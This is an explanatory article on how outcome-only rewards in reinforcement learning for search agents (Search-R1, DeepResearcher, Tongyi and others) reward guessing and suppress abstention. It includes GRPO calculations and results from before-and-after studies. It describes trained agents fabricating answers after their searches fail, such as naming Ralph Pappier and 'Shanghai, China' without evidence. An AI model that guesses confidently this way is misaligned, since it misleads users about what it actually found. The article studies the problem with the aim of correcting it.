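# Outcome-only rewards in reinforcement learning for search agents and the incentive to guess

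## How search agents are trained and what their reward measures

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by querying a search engine, reading the results, and searching again if it needs more. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Many published designs use an outcome-only reward, which means the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An agent gets no reward for abstaining, which means truthfully reporting that the search found no answer, and there is usually no penalty for a wrong answer, so an agent whose search has failed loses nothing by guessing. The experiments that test this incentive directly use models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on Wikipedia questions that all have answers,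 and their results are only weak evidence about the much larger commercial systems.

### One question, from first query to final answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, the older way to connect a language model to a collection of documents, a program searches once with the question as the query and gives the results to the model. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that this can fail on multi-hop questions, which need several linked facts, because the second query has to contain a name that only the first results supply. A search agent can handle these questions because it reads the results of each search before writing the next query.

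*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example. The question asks in what city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The agent reasons that it must first identify the singer, searches for the fragrance, and gets a passage that names Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace and reads that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. After a third, unnecessary search for McComb itself, it answers "McComb, Mississippi". For comparison, the same team trained a model without a search engine, which had only its parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can recall from its weights. When it lacked the answer, it produced a plausible name anyway, writing that the singer was Beyoncé and answering "Houston".

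A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the first reasoning step to the final response. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a growing history that contains the question, the agent's actions so far and the documents each action returned. At each step, the agent uses this history to decide whether to search, which adds a query and its results to the history, or to answer, which ends the rollout. There is no separate action for giving up, so an agent that abstains has to write words such as "not found" as its answer, and the scoring program treats them as an answer.

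### PPO, GRPO and the advantage

In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta$. Jin and colleagues state the goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ a rollout and $r$ the reward. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before training. No term rewards searching itself, so the agent can learn when to search and when to stop only through $r$. The penalty is the only part of the formula that could preserve the model's earlier habits, such as a readiness to admit ignorance, but it is weak. Jin and colleagues set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001, and *InfoAgent* (2025), a paper on another search agent, set it to 0 to encourage new strategies.

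A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the question was. Training therefore compares each reward with a baseline, and the difference is the advantage. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The two common algorithms get their baseline in different ways, as Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, set out. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic, which saves a good deal of memory. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and measures each against the others:

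$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the agent attempts a question five times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.22 and each of the other three about −0.82.

Wang and colleagues point out that the formula gives all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout makes three good queries and then slips at the end, training discourages the queries along with the slip. A lucky guess reinforces whatever came before it, including a decision not to search. The formula also provides no training signal when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. If all five attempts score 0, every numerator is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, as Jayadas and colleagues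 stress. That holds whether the five ended in five different wrong answers or in four wrong answers and one honest "not found".

### Search-R1

Jin and colleagues published Search-R1 in March 2025, and Jayadas and colleagues call it the reference recipe for the approach. Jin and colleagues trained the open Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and reported further runs with 14 billion. The search engine runs locally over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages per query.

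The short, one-paragraph prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to search if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and to answer if it finds "no further external knowledge needed". These instructions don't cover an agent that has searched and still lacks the knowledge. The prompt has no "not found" option, and its only example is of an answer. It also says the model can search as many times as it likes, although the training program stops a rollout after four actions. In the published algorithm an answer counts as an action too, so the fragrance rollout, with three searches and one answer, used all four. If a step contains neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line in which the model tells itself to think again, and that step also counts as an action.

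A rollout mixes the model's own words with retrieved text, so Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved text, leaving its tokens out of the calculation that updates the model. Otherwise, training would push the model to imitate or avoid Wikipedia passages it didn't write. Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's average score over seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431.

The reward is exact match:

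$$r(x,y) = \mathrm{EM}(a_{\mathrm{pred}}, a_{\mathrm{gold}})$$

Search-R1's reward is 1 if the agent's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 if it is not. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the comparison ignores differences in capitalization and punctuation, and a question may have several acceptable references. Search-R1 has no format term (a bonus or penalty for using the prescribed tags). Lin and colleagues list one in their survey, but Jin and colleagues say they left it out because the model already kept to the format well. The reward also does not depend on the queries or passages, so the agent that read about McComb and an agent that happened to remember it would both get 1.

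Jin and colleagues trained for 500 steps, using PPO by default. Their GRPO runs used five rollouts per question. GRPO learned faster, but its reward sometimes collapsed late in training, while PPO stayed stable. The training recipe does produce more correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.431, compared with 0.304 for the same family of models with a single round of retrieval and 0.276 for a model given the same kind of training without a search engine.

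The score does not measure how often the search itself succeeded. Wang and colleagues trained their own agents with the exact-match reward, on the same two question sets and with the same prompt, and then checked whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, it appeared in 59.5% of rollouts. Some of the failures had visible causes, such as skipped searches and repeated or malformed queries, and 23% of all rollouts showed at least one of these faults. But even in the rollouts with none of them, the answer appeared only 64% of the time. Such an agent must therefore often guess or abstain, even on questions that Wikipedia can answer.

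### DeepResearcher

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) moved training onto the live web in *DeepResearcher*, published a month after Search-R1. They objected that using a local copy of Wikipedia assumes the needed information is always there, whereas on the web it may be missing, out of date or buried in a long page. Their agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, has two tools. One sends queries to a web search engine and returns titles, addresses and snippets. The other opens pages, which a separate model reads in segments, keeping what seems relevant and abandoning a page if its first segments aren't useful. Each rollout allows up to 10 tool calls before the final answer. Training uses GRPO with 16 rollouts for each of 256 questions per step, so each update uses 4,096 rollouts. As in Search-R1, they mask the tool outputs.

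At each step, the prompt allows either reasoning followed by a tool call or reasoning followed by an answer "after getting enough information". The answer must be a word, number or phrase without explanation. Again, the prompt has no instruction for a search that never yields enough information.

Zheng and colleagues chose word-level F1 as the reward instead of exact match. F1 is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of words in the agent's answer that occur in the reference, and the share of words in the reference that occur in the agent's answer. It ranges from 0 to 1. A response with missing tags or a broken structure gets −1 regardless of content. The table below applies F1 and exact match to the fragrance question, where the reference is "McComb, Mississippi".

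| Final response | Exact match | F1 with format penalty |
|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 |
| Mississippi | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.5 |
| Houston | 0 | 0 |
| not found | 0 | 0 |
| no answer in the required tags | 0 | −1 |

In the third row, "Jackson, Mississippi" is the wrong birthplace for Spears, but it receives half the reward of the correct answer because half its words match. An abstention scores the same as any wrong answer under exact match, but under F1 it scores lower than wrong answers that share words with the correct one and the same as those that share none. The −1 penalty does not change this because it applies only to a response's format, and neither "not found" nor "Houston" incurs it when placed in the right tags. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report that their trained agent sometimes declines to answer when its search fails, and they note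 that the usual metrics give no credit for this.

### The training questions

Both teams took their questions from existing collections. Zheng and colleagues used Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA, whose questions a single document can usually answer, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which contain multi-hop questions like the one about the fragrance. Jin and colleagues trained on NQ and HotpotQA and kept TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA for testing, along with PopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Many later studies also rely mainly on HotpotQA, whose training portion alone has 90,447 questions.

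Every training question has a reference answer, because a program needs one to score the response automatically. So "there is no answer" is never the correct reply in training. An agent's searches may fail thousands of times, but each time some answer would have earned the full reward.

Zheng and colleagues also filtered their questions. They used a language model to identify questions whose answers change over time, questions that depend on opinion and questions that might lead to harmful replies, and removed them all. A model trained on much of the internet can already recall many of the answers, so it could learn to appear to research a question while answering from memory. To prevent this, they drew 10 responses to each question from the model before reinforcement learning, without search, and removed the question if any response contained the reference answer. The final set had 80,000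 questions, with 10,000 each from NQ and TriviaQA and 30,000 each from the two multi-hop sets.

This filter removes some of the easiest guesses. It cannot distinguish recall from luck, so it discards questions the model knows the answer to and also questions the model can guess correctly within a few tries, such as many with only two possible answers. On the remaining questions, answering from memory should seldom succeed, at least at the start of training, so the agent has a reason to search. The filter does much less to prevent guessing after a search. An agent that has read ten pages about a family of musicians without finding the birthplace in question can still pick a likely town from those pages, and its chance of being right is no longer close to zero.

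### Later agents with the same kind of reward

Later systems have also used outcome-only rewards. The main change since these two systems has been in how a program decides that an answer is correct. Exact match rejects a correct answer if its wording differs from the reference answer, so several teams now use a second language model as a judge. Both *InfoAgent* and *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) use a judge that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

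Tongyi DeepResearch is a larger open agent, with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active at a time. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), its reward is "a pure 0 or 1 signal of answer correctness". The developers saw no need for a format reward because the model goes through a cold start, which is supervised training on example search trajectories before reinforcement learning. They compute the advantage by subtracting the group mean from the reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Two of their other choices are relevant to abstention, though neither was aimed at it. They exclude some failed rollouts from the calculation, including some that hit the length limit before giving an answer. They also remove every question that the starting model always gets wrong from the initial training set, because such questions provide no signal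 with a 0-or-1 reward. It would be most useful for an agent to learn to stop and say it can't answer on those questions.

Papers from 2026 still use this kind of reward. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) uses Search-R1's exact-match reward and adds a reward of −1 for malformed responses. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses F1 but sets any score below 0.3 to zero, a threshold that "Jackson, Mississippi" would still clear. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a judge gives a score from 0 to 1, but only to rollouts that give an explicit final answer, and a rollout can earn a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. The tool-call requirement stops the agent from earning a reward by guessing without research, but it can still do so by guessing after research.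 Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, describe reliance on sparse, outcome-based supervision as a weakness of this way of training search agents. Their concern, like that of Wang and colleagues, is that a single score at the end makes it hard to tell which step deserved the credit, which is a separate problem from guessing.

Some designs include a format reward, which gives a little credit for ending a rollout with an answer, even an incorrect one. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes this reward as widely used. Jayadas and colleagues tested a version in which a well-formed answer with no matching word gets 0.1 instead of 0. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model three times with each of three rewards (exact match, F1, and F1 with the 0.1 floor). Exact match came last every time, even when success was measured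 by exact match. They had expected the choice of reward to matter because GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts in a group, and partial credit gives those rollouts more distinct scores.

They also discuss an earlier study, with models of 3 billion parameters and more, in which an agent trained on plain F1 stopped giving final answers altogether. Their own F1 runs did not collapse in this way, and they leave the cause open. When a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn 0, the agent's only incentive to answer is the chance of being right, and in the earlier study that incentive was not enough to keep the agent answering.

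### Accuracy, precision and abstention rate

A hypothetical agent that receives 100 questions illustrates what an outcome-only reward measures. The agent answers 50 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 20.

Its accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions, 50 out of 100, or 50%. Its precision is correct answers divided by the questions it chose to answer, 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. This precision counts questions, unlike the precision used in F1, which counts matching words. Its abstention rate is the share of all questions on which it abstained, 20 out of 100, or 20%. Some papers combine these figures into a composite score, but the three are enough to describe what the agent did.

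With an exact-match or 0-or-1 reward, the average reward over the 100 questions is 0.50, the same as the accuracy. If the same agent instead guesses on the 20 questions where it had abstained and gets 2 right, its accuracy rises to 52% and its average reward to 0.52. Its precision falls from 62.5% to 52%, and its wrong answers increase from 30 to 48.

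## Why a correctness-only reward makes guessing pay

The hypothetical agent gained 0.02 in average reward by guessing on its 20 hard questions, although 18 of the guesses were wrong. Other numbers give the same result. Suppose an agent has finished searching and its best candidate answer has probability $p$ of being correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected rewards are

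$$\mathbb{E}[\text{answer}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{abstain}] = 0$$

Because abstaining earns nothing, answering has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above 0. In the example $p$ was 0.1, but 0.01 would also have been enough. The agent therefore doesn't need a good estimate of $p$. It would need one if abstaining earned some credit, because it would have to judge whether its confidence was high enough to give that credit up.

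### The exam argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and none for a blank or a wrong one. The student loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains a point. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A date picked at random has about 1 chance in 365 of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, compared with zero for "I don't know".

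Their formal version starts from a grader $g_c$ for a question $c$. The grader is binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1, gives 1 to at least one response, and gives 0 to every abstention. The test-taker doesn't know which response earns the point, but has beliefs about it, written as a probability distribution $\rho_c$ over possible graders. Their Observation 1 is that for any such beliefs

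$$\mathcal{A}_c \cap \underset{r \in \mathcal{R}_c}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{g_c \sim \rho_c}[\,g_c(r)\,] = \emptyset$$

where $\mathcal{R}_c$ is the set of plausible responses and $\mathcal{A}_c$ the abstentions among them. In words, an abstention is never among the responses with the highest expected score. The proof, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give in full, takes only a few lines. Some response must be correct and the number of plausible responses is finite, so their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1. At least one response therefore has a probability above 0, and that response beats every abstention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that the best strategy under binary grading is never to abstain.

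The proof assumes that a correct response exists. On a question with no answer, a guess and an abstention both score 0, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, points out that some real-world questions have no available answer, however well a model can search. But search agents train only on questions with reference answers, so the assumption holds throughout their training.

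In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four commercial models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, with and without a simple precaution. With the precaution, each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This lowered accuracy for all four models, including from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. Wrong answers fell much further, from about 28% to 9% of questions for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 (calculated by subtraction from the paper's scores). A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy alone would reject the precaution for every model.

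Kalai and colleagues discuss test scores and how developers use them to choose models, but they don't analyse reinforcement learning rewards for search agents. Their argument carries over easily because exact match is a binary grader by their definition, and Jin and colleagues use it both to train Search-R1 and to test it. But Kalai and colleagues assume a test-taker who knows the scoring rule, while nobody tells a search agent how its answers earn rewards. Training has to replace that knowledge by making some kinds of rollout more likely than others. So Observation 1 shows which behaviour scores best, but not whether training will produce it.

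### What searching adds

An agent that can look things up has less need to guess, and Kalai and colleagues agree that retrieval reduces false statements. But they note that binary grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". Binary grading creates this incentive for any language model, with or without a search tool.

A search agent can also give up before it has finished looking. Suppose an agent has searched once, and its best guess so far has a 10% chance of being right. Another search would find the answer 40% of the time, and the agent would then answer correctly in 90% of cases. If the second search fails, its best remaining guess has a 5% chance. The expected reward of searching again and then answering is

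$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.39$$

An agent that abstains after the first search therefore gives up 0.39, not just the 0.10 that an immediate guess was worth. Most of that loss, 0.36, comes from the chance of finding the answer with a second search, and developers have good reason to want agents to keep searching. The other 0.03 comes from guessing after both searches have failed. An outcome-only reward encourages both the second search and the final guess, without distinguishing between them.

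*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training method that gives some credit for abstention, says that standard rewards encourage exhaustive exploration and discourage any admission of uncertainty. Search-R1's rules create the same incentives. Searches carry no penalty, and the agent can take at most four actions, including the answer, so it can do no better than to search up to three times and then answer, whatever the searches return.

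### A group of eight rollouts

Training changes the model through advantages, which depend on how the other rollouts in the group did. Liu and colleagues sample eight rollouts per question. Suppose that in one such group, one rollout guesses correctly, six give wrong answers and one abstains. With a 0-or-1 reward the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.331, so the GRPO formula gives

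$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38$$

(The sample form of the standard deviation would give +2.47 and −0.35.) The abstention and the six wrong answers get the same advantage, −0.38. The correct rollout was also a guess, and when it is included, the advantages of the seven rollouts that answered add up to +0.38, an average of about +0.05 each. On balance, the update makes answering more likely and abstaining less likely, even though six of the seven answers were wrong, and it would do so even if the correct answer were pure luck.

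In general, if a share $m$ of the group is correct, an abstention has an advantage of $-\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$. The table gives the values for eight rollouts. Like the other calculations here, they were worked out from the published formula, not measured in a training run.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an abstention or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no signal | no signal |
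| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A correctness-only reward discourages abstention most on questions the agent usually gets right. This is reasonable, since an agent that succeeds seven times out of eight should answer. The effect weakens as questions get harder, but it never reverses. Even when the agent succeeds only one time in eight, an abstention still has a negative advantage, though many users would prefer to hear that the search found nothing.

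Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *To Answer or to Abstain*, another paper on rewarding search agents for abstaining, that the binary reward "fundamentally fails to supervise" abstention. This is true in that the reward never distinguishes an honest abstention from a fabricated answer. But abstention does get a training signal, which is negative in any group with a correct answer.

The choice of algorithm changes the size of these advantages more than their sign. Tongyi DeepResearch subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give +0.875 for the correct guess and −0.125 for each of the rest. Under PPO, if the critic predicts a reward of 0.3, a wrong answer and an abstention both fall 0.3 below the prediction.

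A rollout's length can also matter. The GRPO objective that Jin and colleagues give for Search-R1 averages each rollout's contribution over the tokens the model wrote itself. Suppose an abstaining rollout has 100 such tokens, because the agent gave up after one search, and a rollout with a wrong answer has 300. Their advantages are equal, but each token of the abstention is discouraged three times as strongly as each token of the wrong answer. This effect follows from the formula, and its importance in a real run would depend on how often agents abstain early.

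### Partial credit, yes/no questions and format penalties

DeepResearcher uses word-level F1 as its reward, which gives some wrong answers partial credit. If the reference answer is "Robert Smith", "John Smith" scores 0.5 and "not found" scores 0. Suppose one of the six wrong answers in the group of eight is a half-match like this. The rewards are then 1, 0.5 and six zeros, and the advantages are about +2.33 for the correct answer, +0.90 for "John Smith" and −0.54 for the abstention. Training now directly reinforces a wrong answer, and the abstention's advantage is lower than it was under exact match because the half-match raises the group's mean.

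Partial credit of this sort also changes how an agent should guess. An agent that has found the right family but not the right member can earn some reward from the surname alone. With F1, the expected reward for answering is the average overlap with the reference, not the probability of being right, and it can be well above 0 even when the chance of a fully correct answer is close to 0. Zheng and colleagues used F1 because their questions have short reference answers that an agent can word in several ways, but F1 also gives credit for near misses.

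Yes/no questions raise the value of a guess even when the reward gives no partial credit. An agent that tosses a coin is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. If seven rollouts toss a coin and the eighth abstains, the most likely results are three or four correct answers, which give the abstention an advantage of about −0.77 or −1.00. On average, 127 of every 128 such groups contain at least one correct answer. The same holds for other questions with two options, such as which of two people was born first.

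How much this matters depends on how many such questions remain in the training set. DeepResearcher's filter uses 10 attempts per question, so a question the model answers by coin toss would survive only about once in 1,024 times. But a question for which the model always picks the wrong option would survive every time, so the filter reduces the share of two-option questions without eliminating them.

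Format penalties discourage a different way of not answering. DeepResearcher gives malformed responses a reward of −1, so an agent does worse if it stops without giving an answer, or explains outside the tags that its search failed, than if it makes up an answer in the correct format. Giving an answer that has probability $p$ of being exactly right raises the agent's expected reward by at least $1 + p$.

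In a group with no correct answer, the penalty can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose six rollouts give wrong answers, one writes "not found" inside the tags, and one ends without an answer. The rewards are seven zeros and one −1. The incomplete rollout has an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven have +0.38 each. The tagged abstention gets a positive advantage for once, but so does every wrong answer. Training on such a group teaches the agent to put something in the answer tags, regardless of what it is. Since the prompt specifies a word, number or phrase and never mentions "not found", the agent is much more likely to put a name there.

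### Questions that no rollout answers correctly

GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout scores 0, so it can discourage abstention only if some rollout in the group scores higher than the others. On the questions where abstention would be most useful, every rollout often scores 0, so the incentive to guess is absent from many of the cases where it would do the most harm.

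The chance that a group contains at least one correct answer depends on the group's size. The table gives this chance for the group sizes used in the GRPO runs of Search-R1 (5), BAPO (8) and DeepResearcher (16), assuming that every rollout answers and that rollouts succeed or fail independently.

| Chance that one guess is right | Group of 5 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 81% |
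| 1% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If a guess is correct 10% of the time, groups produce a signal often enough for the agent to learn from lucky guesses. At 1%, most groups have no effect, but the rare success gets a large advantage. A single correct rollout in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about +2.65 for eight rollouts and +3.87 for sixteen. Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct rollout, which helps the agent learn hard questions but also rewards more lucky guesses.

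The pressure against abstention thus comes almost entirely from questions that the agent sometimes gets right. Training will suppress abstention on hopeless questions too only if what the agent learns on solvable ones generalises, which seems likely, at least in part. The agent uses the same weights on every question, and two failed searches may look much the same whether or not a third would succeed. An agent that has learned to write a name after two failed searches on solvable questions will probably do the same on hopeless ones.

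But the formulas don't require the habit of answering to spread to hopeless questions. If the model could tell these from merely hard ones, it could keep abstaining on them without losing reward, because abstaining there earns the same as guessing. How far the habit spreads is therefore an empirical question. Groups in which every attempt fails provide no signal to preserve abstention, since abstaining never earns a higher reward than a wrong answer in the right format. If training on other questions makes the model abstain less, these groups will not reverse the change.

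Some design choices reduce the number of these groups. Tongyi DeepResearch removed questions that the starting model always got wrong, so a larger share of the remaining questions could produce a signal, and any signal about abstention was negative. F1 also reduces the number, by giving partial credit to wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is "Robert Smith", and one rollout answers "John Smith" while the other seven score 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165, so "John Smith" gets an advantage of +2.65. A correct answer got the same advantage in the earlier group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between a reward of 0.5 and a reward of 1. Under exact match, this group would have produced no signal. F1 instead reinforces the wrong name as strongly as if it were right, and it discourages abstention on a question that no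 rollout answered correctly.

The complete absence of a signal is also particular to GRPO. A PPO critic can predict a positive reward on a question that no rollout answers correctly, which gives wrong answers and abstentions negative advantages. These advantages are equal, so such a question still does not train the agent to prefer abstaining.

### The pull of the starting model

The other limit is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which works to preserve any habit of abstaining. A simplified case gives a sense of how weak it is. Treat the end of a rollout as a single choice between abstaining, which earns 0, and a guess that is right with probability $p$. If training finds the exact optimum of Search-R1's objective, the odds of answering are

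$$\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi(\text{abstain})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{abstain})} \; e^{\,p/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model abstains 20% of the time at this point, so its odds of answering are 4 to 1. Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. If a guess has a 1% chance of being right, the exponential factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the optimal agent abstains about once in 88,000 cases. If the chance is 0.1%, the factor is about 2.7 and the agent abstains about 8% of the time. At 0.01%, it abstains about 18% of the time, close to the original 20%.

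With a coefficient this small, the penalty keeps the agent abstaining only when a guess would almost certainly be wrong. It preserves even less abstention in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the reward for a rare success but leaves the penalty unchanged. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, though. Search-R1 trains for 500 steps, and PPO and GRPO both clip the objective, which limits how far it rewards each update for changing the policy. An agent may keep some of its starting model's caution because training ended before removing it.

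This could explain why the agent that Zheng and colleagues trained sometimes declines to answer, a behaviour that seems to count against the whole argument. Based on a qualitative analysis, they say this honesty emerges from training. But examples from a trained agent can't show whether training created the habit or failed to remove it, and only the second explanation follows naturally from the reward they used.

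Abstention also becomes harder to eliminate as it gets rarer, because an abstention can get a negative advantage only if it appears in a rollout. If an agent abstains 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight rollouts contain an abstention. Reinforcing answers still reduces abstention indirectly, but the rate would probably approach zero slowly. Zhang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter agents with no credit for abstaining. After training, the agent trained from scratch abstained 1.7% of the time, and the one given a cold start abstained 1.2% of the time. These rates are low, as the argument predicts, but we can't tell whether the reward caused them without knowing the rates before training.

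## What training does to "I don't know"

One can test whether training removes abstention by giving a model the same questions before and after training, with a prompt that lets it abstain both times. Liu and colleagues did roughly this before designing their own training method. The "before" model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the 7-billion-parameter model in most of these experiments. The "after" model was ReSearch, a search agent that another team had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. ReSearch's reward combined F1 with a format check and gave no credit for abstaining.

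### Before and after on 80 questions

Liu and colleagues added a sentence to each model's prompt telling it to output "I DON'T KNOW" if its reasoning couldn't solve the question. They tested the models on 80 multi-hop questions, 20 each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 (41.25%) | 41 (51.25%) |
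| Wrong | 32 (40%) | 36 (45%) |
| Abstained | 15 (18.75%) | 3 (3.75%) |
| Precision | 50.76% | 53.24% |

The counts follow from the published percentages. (The paper gives ReSearch's abstention rate as 3.65%, but 3 out of 80 is 3.75%, and only 3 abstentions fit the published precision.)

Some of this drop is harmless, because an agent that finds more answers has less reason to abstain, and ReSearch got eight more questions right. A fairer comparison includes only the questions each model failed to answer correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 47 and abstained on 15 of them, or 32%. ReSearch failed on 39 and abstained on 3, or 8%, about a quarter of Qwen's rate.

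The drop in abstention also explains why precision rose by only 2.5 points while accuracy rose by 10. If ReSearch had still abstained on 32% of its failures, its precision would have been about 61%.

With 80 questions, the 95% confidence intervals for the abstention rate are about 12% to 29% before training and 1% to 10% after, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The rise in wrong answers from 32 to 36 could easily be chance. A larger sample gave a similar abstention rate before training. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same instruction on 725 questions from the same four sets, and it abstained on about 20%, judging by their accuracy and precision scores.

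The larger problem is that another team trained ReSearch, using 19,938 MuSiQue questions and its own prompt, and Liu and colleagues added the abstention instruction only at test time. Training may have reduced the model's general tendency to abstain, or it may have fitted the model so closely to one prompt that an extra sentence had little effect. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. It also measures the effect of the whole training process, not just the effect of giving no credit for abstention.

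### Removing the evidence

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, ran a more direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with the Search-R1 recipe, then gave it questions whose evidence they had hidden and measured abstention under a prompt that permitted it. For each question, they hid the Wikipedia passage that stated the answer. They then queried the search engine with the question, the answer and the hidden passage, and kept hiding passages until no result revealed the answer. An agent that relies on its search results should always abstain on these questions.

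Before training, the model abstained on 47% of them. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% across the three random seeds Yang and colleagues used.

All the training questions had answers, but abstention here also fell sharply on questions whose answers the agent could not find. The formulas had not settled whether the habit of answering would spread to such questions.

Another measurement by Yang and colleagues suggests why. Every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. The untrained model must therefore have abstained on roughly 37% to 42% of the same questions when the evidence was present. It hardly distinguished unanswerable questions from hard ones, so it had little basis for treating them differently after training.

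The untrained model had reason to be cautious. Even with all the evidence available, the three untrained Qwen models tested (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the released Search-R1 answered only 17% to 26% of the questions correctly, so a model that abstains on 40% of such questions will often be right to do so. But the untrained model's abstentions reflected general difficulty much more than the absence of evidence.

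Yang and colleagues also compared the released 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 with the model it was trained from. On seven ordinary question sets, Search-R1 abstained 5 to 15 percentage points less often. Abstention also fell in their own training runs, by a larger amount.

### Changing only the reward

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the reward caused the drop, because any long training on search questions might have the same effect. Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the reward in a test of their own method. They trained two sets of agents on the same 5,000 questions with otherwise matching settings, rewarding one set only for correctness and giving the other some credit for abstaining as well. With the credit, their 3-billion-parameter agent abstained on 16.8% of test questions. Without it, accuracy and precision were both 45.1%, which is possible only if the agent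 never abstained. The agents with 7 and 14 billion parameters also never abstained when rewarded only for correctness. So reinforcement learning on search questions doesn't have to eliminate abstention, and the reward makes a large difference.

In their 14-billion-parameter run with the credit, the abstention rate fell from 20% to 5% in just the first 60 steps, while the average correctness reward rose from 0.3 to 0.5. The training program withheld the credit at first so that the agent would learn to search before it learned to abstain. It was set to turn the credit on whenever the abstention rate fell below 5%, so this run can't show how much further the rate would have fallen without the credit.

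In one of their examples, a 14-billion-parameter agent trained only for correctness answers a question instead of abstaining. The question was where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The agent's first search returned nothing about the film, and the agent noted this. The search did return a page about Ralph Pappier, an Argentine director, so the agent searched again to check whether the film was his. It got the same page, which didn't mention the film. The agent then wrote that Pappier was the director, looked up his birthplace and answered "Shanghai, China".

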